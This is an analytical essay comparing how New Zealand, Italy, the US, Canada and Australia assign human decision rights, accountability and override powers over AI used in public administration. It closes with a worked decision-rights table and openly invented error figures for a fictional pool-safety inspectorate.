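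New Zealand's wording is better because it connects the decision to legal authority. In its guide, the Ministry for Regulation wants "authorised decision-makers, not automated systems" to make decisions that affect rights, obligations or public trust. A technical expert without a delegation would not qualify. Each regulator still has to work out who holds the power under its own legislation, and may depart from the guide because it isn't binding.

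Italy's law sets the boundary differently for judges, doctors and public officials. Article 15 reserves to judges every decision on interpreting the law, weighing facts and evidence, and adopting measures. Article 7 always leaves medical decisions to doctors. Article 14 is weaker because it does not reserve the weighing of evidence to officials. It allows public bodies to use AI "in funzione strumentale e di supporto" (as an instrument and a support), while respecting the decision-making power of the person responsible. An Italian official could therefore argue that a model may assess the documents in a case as long as the official makes the final decision. A judge could not argue this, because Article 15 reserves that assessment to judges.

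"Support" is hard to define. New Zealand's Department of Conservation has an AI assistant that answers questions about long statutory documents and cites the passages it relied on. Advisers use the answers when they process applications for activities on public land, and authorised officials still make the final decision. About 30 of the 80 to 100 staff who could use the assistant do so repeatedly. This is support in the ordinary sense, but if the assistant misses a condition deep in a long document, a new adviser may never learn that the condition exists.

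M-25-21 does not reserve decisions to people, but it requires agencies to apply minimum safeguards to *high-impact* uses of AI. A use is high-impact if the system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights, safety or certain other interests. This applies whether or not a person oversees the system, so an agency can't avoid the safeguards just by having someone approve the output.

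It can be hard to tell when a model's output is a "principal" basis for a decision. Suppose an agency combines a model's score with four other factors that rarely change the result. The agency might call the score one factor in five, but a court that followed the SCHUFA ruling would look at how strongly the agency relied on it. Vought reduces this problem by listing uses, including food safety mechanisms and the enforcement of trade restrictions, that agencies must presume to be high-impact if the AI is a principal basis for the decision. An official who thinks a listed use falls outside the definition of high-impact must explain why in writing, and the agency must publish a summary.

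### Naming the person who answers

Before a US agency deploys a high-impact system, it must complete an impact assessment that includes "a signature from the individual accepting the risk". Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the signatory must receive the reviewer's comments. Under the memorandum that sets these requirements, agencies should place this responsibility at the "lowest appropriate level", preferably with an official who already answers for the program's results.

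This signature is separate from the authorization to operate, which covers an information system's security, so one system may need both. The signature identifies who accepted the tool's risks for the agency, but not who is accountable when a caseworker follows the tool and wrongly refuses someone a loan.

Australia's policy has a similar gap. According to the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), agencies must keep a register of the AI uses that the policy covers, assign an accountable owner to each and assess its impact before deployment. The APS Academy, which trains federal public servants, describes a second role, the accountable official, who is responsible for implementing the policy across the agency. Neither role carries the statutory power to make the decisions the AI informs.

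The Australian Government's *Human-centred values*, part of the guidance on assessing AI uses, suggests that agencies consider ways to ensure that "the agency itself, or the relevant decision-maker" stays accountable. The "or" is a weakness because, after a mistake, the decision-maker can blame the agency for supplying a bad tool and the agency can blame the decision-maker for trusting it. An agency's own policy should specify which mistakes each is responsible for.

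Article 14 goes to the other extreme by making the person "l'unica responsabile", the only one responsible, for measures and procedures that involve AI. This prevents an official from sharing responsibility with a program. But one official may run a procedure while another signs the measure, and it may be that neither chose the software. If a ministry gives 500 officials a faulty tool, a literal reading would hold each of them solely responsible for the resulting measures, and the person who bought the tool would not be responsible.

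The law left some of the detail to the Italian Government, which has sent the Senate a draft decree covering the use of AI in public administration, health, work and justice. The decree could usefully separate responsibility for choosing a system from responsibility for deciding a case.

### Overriding one result and stopping the system

The power to stop the system protects everyone whose case comes next, and it usually belongs to somebody more senior than the person who can override the result in a single case.

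In November 2024 Canada proposed adding an express override to its directive. Under the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), at all four levels people "can override decisions made by the system", and at levels III and IV they must also review its results for accuracy and appropriateness. The proposal would add a power missing from the 2023 wording, but it doesn't specify who may use it. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its summary, *Progress on AI in government*, lists stronger senior accountability, testing and monitoring among the main changes and does not mention overrides.

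New Zealand leaves the wording to each regulator. The Ministry for Regulation's *Steps to success*, a checklist for leaders, asks whether "points for human review, intervention, appeal and override" are clearly defined, and whether the regulator can adjust, pause or withdraw the system. Under the checklist, leaders who can't answer yes should pause and fix the problem. But a regulator could answer yes even if only the chief executive can use the override. At Hutt City Council, one of the guide's examples, the officers who make the statutory decisions can override the AI or roll it back at any time.

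M-25-21 has the firmest rule on stopping an AI use. If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum safeguards, the agency "must safely discontinue" it, whether or not a junior employee is willing to intervene. However, the Chief AI Officer can waive a safeguard if following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power, so a named official is responsible for each exception. The officer must also report each waiver to the White House budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year.

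The memorandum also requires a fail-safe where practicable, and recognises that some safety mechanisms must act immediately. Requiring a person to approve the shutdown of a leaking chlorine pump would make people less safe. A framework that reserves decisions for humans should therefore allow automatic emergency actions and name someone to check them afterwards.

The UK AI Playbook asks for "meaningful human control at the right stages". The phrase rightly suggests that control may have to start before the final approval. But each department has to decide what counts as meaningful and which stages are right, so the wording allows very weak arrangements as well as good ones.

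### Skills, records and human review

M-25-21 requires training that enables operators to "interpret and act on" an AI system's output, but the phrase does not mention rejecting it. Canada's 2023 text requires no training at level I, but requires documentation at level II, courses at level III, and recurring courses with proof of completion at level IV. Proof that someone completed a course does not show that they can spot a mistake. Italy requires public bodies to take measures to train staff, but they must pay for this from their existing resources.

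The Ministry for Regulation sets a more useful standard, that people should make decisions they can "explain and defend independently of what the AI suggested". A regulator could test this by asking an officer to justify a past decision with the software's output hidden. The standard is demanding for a public service with little experience of these tools. In a 2025 census of New Zealand's public servants, 67 per cent had never tried AI for work and 12 per cent used it daily or weekly. None of the training clauses specifies what share of errors a reviewer must catch. In experiments, even trained physicians have followed bad advice.

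Article 14 requires public bodies to make their use of AI traceable. New Zealand's checklist asks for audit trails so that "the decision path can be reconstructed". The guide links this to section 23 of the country's Official Information Act, which gives people a right to ask how an agency reached a decision that affects them. An audit trail can show which version of a model ran and who approved its output, but may not show whether that person would have decided differently without the software.

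Canada's 2024 proposals would have departments record overrides, complaints and unexpected impacts, and use these records to find problems. The records would reveal a program that staff often correct, but not a faulty one whose results they always accept.

M-25-21 promises "timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts, when appropriate", and agencies may use an existing appeal process. Canada's 2023 text requires departments to provide any recourse that applies, but it doesn't create a right where none exists. The 2024 proposals would also require recourse to be "timely, effective, and easy to access". New Zealand's guide supports an appeal to a human.

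None of this specifies what the human reviewer may do. A good clause would let the reviewer consider new evidence and replace the result, and would set a deadline.

### The faults that recur

The phrase "human in the loop" often hides the fact that the human has no power to reject the software's finding. Suppose an agency's policy says, "A human will remain in the loop for all enforcement decisions." A clerk who forwards the software's notices would satisfy it. The agency could instead write, "A senior inspector decides whether to issue each notice, reads the evidence first, and may reject the software's finding without anyone's approval." The second version is specific enough for an auditor to check whether the agency follows it.

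In a May 2026 checklist, the EDPS (2026) says that oversight should be "clearly defined, properly documented" and proportionate to the risk. People tend to interpret vague words in whatever way suits them, as cloud providers did with FedRAMP's "authorization". National guidance has to fit hundreds of agencies and can't name every officer, so some vagueness there is reasonable. That reason doesn't apply to an agency that copies the national phrase into its own procedures, because it can name its own officers.

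Accountability without authority is harder to see, because naming an accountable person makes a policy look complete. Australia's aged care assessors took the blame for results they could not change. The person accountable for an AI use may be in the same position if the technology department controls the contract, the budget and the off switch. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* notes that the EU's AI Act guards against this by requiring overseers to have authority. An agency should ask what each accountable person could do by the end of the day if they found a serious fault. If they could only email someone about it, the agency has not given them enough authority.

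The frameworks differ most on selecting cases. New Zealand's guide recommends AI for prioritising inspections and lists sorting applications by risk among the lower-risk uses. Canada's directive covers sorting cases by machine-defined criteria, and the Government of Canada counts launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision. Vought recognises that AI can create risk when it "silently declines to take an action", but the safeguards apply only if the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect.

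Canada's approach is the strongest of these, but it is still written from the point of view of the person selected. To protect customers and workers at sites the software does not select, a framework would have to name someone accountable for those cases.

The frameworks give some attention to vendors' changes, but the usual trigger, a significant change, comes too late. M-25-21 requires a new assessment after a *significant modification*, a change that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier tests or training misleading. In Canada, retraining a model does not bring an older system under the directive unless it significantly affects how the system works. In both cases, the agency can't know whether a change was significant until it tests the new version, and it may not have been told that there is one.

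Canada's 2023 text partly solves this by requiring vendors to deliver every released version of proprietary components to the department, which can test them or let outsiders audit them. That works for software the department installs, but a company that offers a language model over the internet is unlikely to hand over the model. New Zealand advises regulators to put updates, monitoring and audit rights in the contract. Agencies could adopt the inspection bodies' rule and validate every change, however small, before use, but vendors would have to announce each one.

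### A decision-rights table for a fictional inspectorate

A hypothetical Pool Safety Inspectorate oversees 10,000 public swimming pools. Its software reads their water records and flags pools that seem to break the rules. Reviewers check the flags, and senior inspectors issue penalty notices. Private organisations approved by the Inspectorate certify the equipment that adds chlorine. A first attempt at dividing the work might look like this.

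| Act | Software | Reviewer | Authorised organisation | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Certify** that the chlorine equipment meets the standard | Compares test results with the standard; drafts findings | Checks the original evidence | Tests the equipment and issues the certificate | A certification manager at the authorised organisation who took no part in the tests |
| **Accept** the remaining risk of using the flagging software | Logs its faults and results | Checks the tests and lists the remaining risks | May test the software | The Inspectorate's operations director, in writing |
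| **Affirm** that a pool complies and will continue to comply | Collects the water records; lists gaps | Tells the signatory about problems | Supplies test results | A named director of the company that runs the pool |
| **Enforce** by issuing a penalty notice | Flags pools; drafts notices | Confirms or clears each flag | Supplies evidence on request | A senior inspector with a written delegation, who may reject any flag or draft |

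The table already avoids some of the faults in the frameworks. It assigns each act to a decision-maker with a position and a power, and only one of the four decision-makers works for the authorised organisation. The software column contains no decisions. A lawyer could approve the table, but it doesn't show how many pools would get a wrong notice.

### Testing the table with invented figures

All the figures in this test are invented. Of the 10,000 pools, 400 break the rules. The software flags 360 of these and 288 pools that comply, for a total of 648 flags. It classifies 9,672 pools correctly, so the vendor could truthfully call it almost 97 per cent accurate. Yet 44 per cent of its flags are wrong, because compliant pools far outnumber non-compliant ones.

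The reviewers wrongly clear 5 per cent of the true flags, or 18 pools, and the other 342 correctly get notices. If the senior inspectors sign whatever the reviewers confirm, the number of wrong notices depends on how many of the 288 false flags the reviewers reject.

| Result | Reviewers reject 80% of false flags | Reviewers reject 20% of false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Correct notices | 342 | 342 |
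| Wrong notices | About 58 | About 230 |
| Share of notices that are wrong | 14% | 40% |
| Breaches that get no notice | 58 | 58 |

Both groups of reviewers follow the decision-rights table. They have the same title, see the same flags and have the same power to clear them, but one group lets through four times as many wrong notices as the other. A reader therefore can't tell from the table whether the review works.

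The better group also produces a misleading total. Of the roughly 400 notices the Inspectorate issued, about 58 went to pools that were not in breach, and about 58 pools in breach got none. The annual report could still make enforcement look perfect, because the number of notices matches the number of pools in breach.

Reviewers wrongly cleared 18 of those 58 missed breaches. The other 40 never reached a reviewer because the software did not flag them, so neither better reviewers nor a stronger override would help with those. In the first table, the software's role is only that it "flags pools", as though flagging decided nothing. In effect, the software closed 9,352 cases, and the table lists no person as responsible for them.

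Making the software flag more pools would catch more of the breaches it misses, but whoever sets the threshold needs to know how good the reviewers are. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 20 of the 40 missed breaches but would also flag another 480 compliant pools. The Inspectorate would then issue 19 more correct notices with either set of reviewers, but 96 more wrong ones with the better reviewers and 384 more with the worse ones.

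A vendor's update could do similar damage without anyone choosing it. If a new version doubled the false flags to 576, wrong notices would rise to about 115 with the better reviewers and about 461 with the worse ones. The first table would allow this because the operations director accepted the risk of "the software" rather than of a particular version.

### The revised table

The certification row can stay as it was. The revised table ties acceptance to one version of the software and divides enforcement into the three points where someone's decision can affect a pool.

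| Act | Software | Reviewer | Authorised organisation | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accept** the remaining risk | Runs only in the approved version | Tests each new version on the same past cases | May run the tests but not approve a version | The operations director, who approves each version and must suspend it if errors pass a limit set in advance |
| **Affirm** compliance | Collects the water records; lists gaps | Tells the signatory about problems | Supplies test results | A named director of the pool company, who may not treat the lack of a flag as proof of compliance |
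| **Enforce: choose pools to examine** | Ranks and flags pools | Examines the flagged pools and a sample of the others | Reports dangerous pools it comes across | The chief inspector, who sets the threshold and the sample and answers for what they miss |
| **Enforce: clear a flag** | Shows the records behind the flag | Recommends clearing it, citing a fact from those records | Supplies evidence on request | A senior inspector, or a reviewer with a written delegation to clear flags |
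| **Enforce: issue a notice** | Drafts the notice | Sets out the evidence for and against | Tests the water on request | A senior inspector, who needs evidence from a visit as well as the flag |

Under the arrangement in the last row, much of the burden of weak review shifts from the pools to the Inspectorate. Inspectors would visit about 400 pools before issuing notices if the better reviewers did the work, and about 572 if the worse ones did. Most of the extra visits would find clean water, not lead to a wrong penalty. However, a pool that broke the rules last week may have fixed the problem before the inspector arrives. The Inspectorate could allow notices without a visit where a pool's own signed records prove the breach.

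The Inspectorate could find out how good its reviewers are by visiting 100 flagged pools chosen at random, including those the reviewers wanted to clear. About 44 of the flags would be false. Reviewers who reject 80 per cent of false flags would have caught about 35 of them, and reviewers who reject 20 per cent about nine. Even this small sample would distinguish the two groups and give the operations director a reason to suspend the software or retrain the reviewers.

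Finding the 40 unflagged breaches is much more expensive. Only one in 234 unflagged pools breaks the rules, so 200 random visits would find fewer than one breach on average, and the Inspectorate would need about 700 visits to find three. It could get more from the same money by combining a small random sample with other sources, such as complaints from swimmers, reports of illness and warnings from the organisations that test the equipment. The chief inspector may reasonably decide that 700 extra visits cost too much. Under the revised table, the chief inspector has to make and defend that choice, which the first table did not require of anyone.

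The revised table also gives the senior inspectors more work. At 20 minutes each, the 648 flags would take them 216 hours to decide, so the Inspectorate would probably delegate the simplest clearances to reviewers. The operations director should set the limit that triggers a suspension before the first test results arrive, because it will be harder to choose a strict limit once the Inspectorate has paid for the software and knows the software would fail it.
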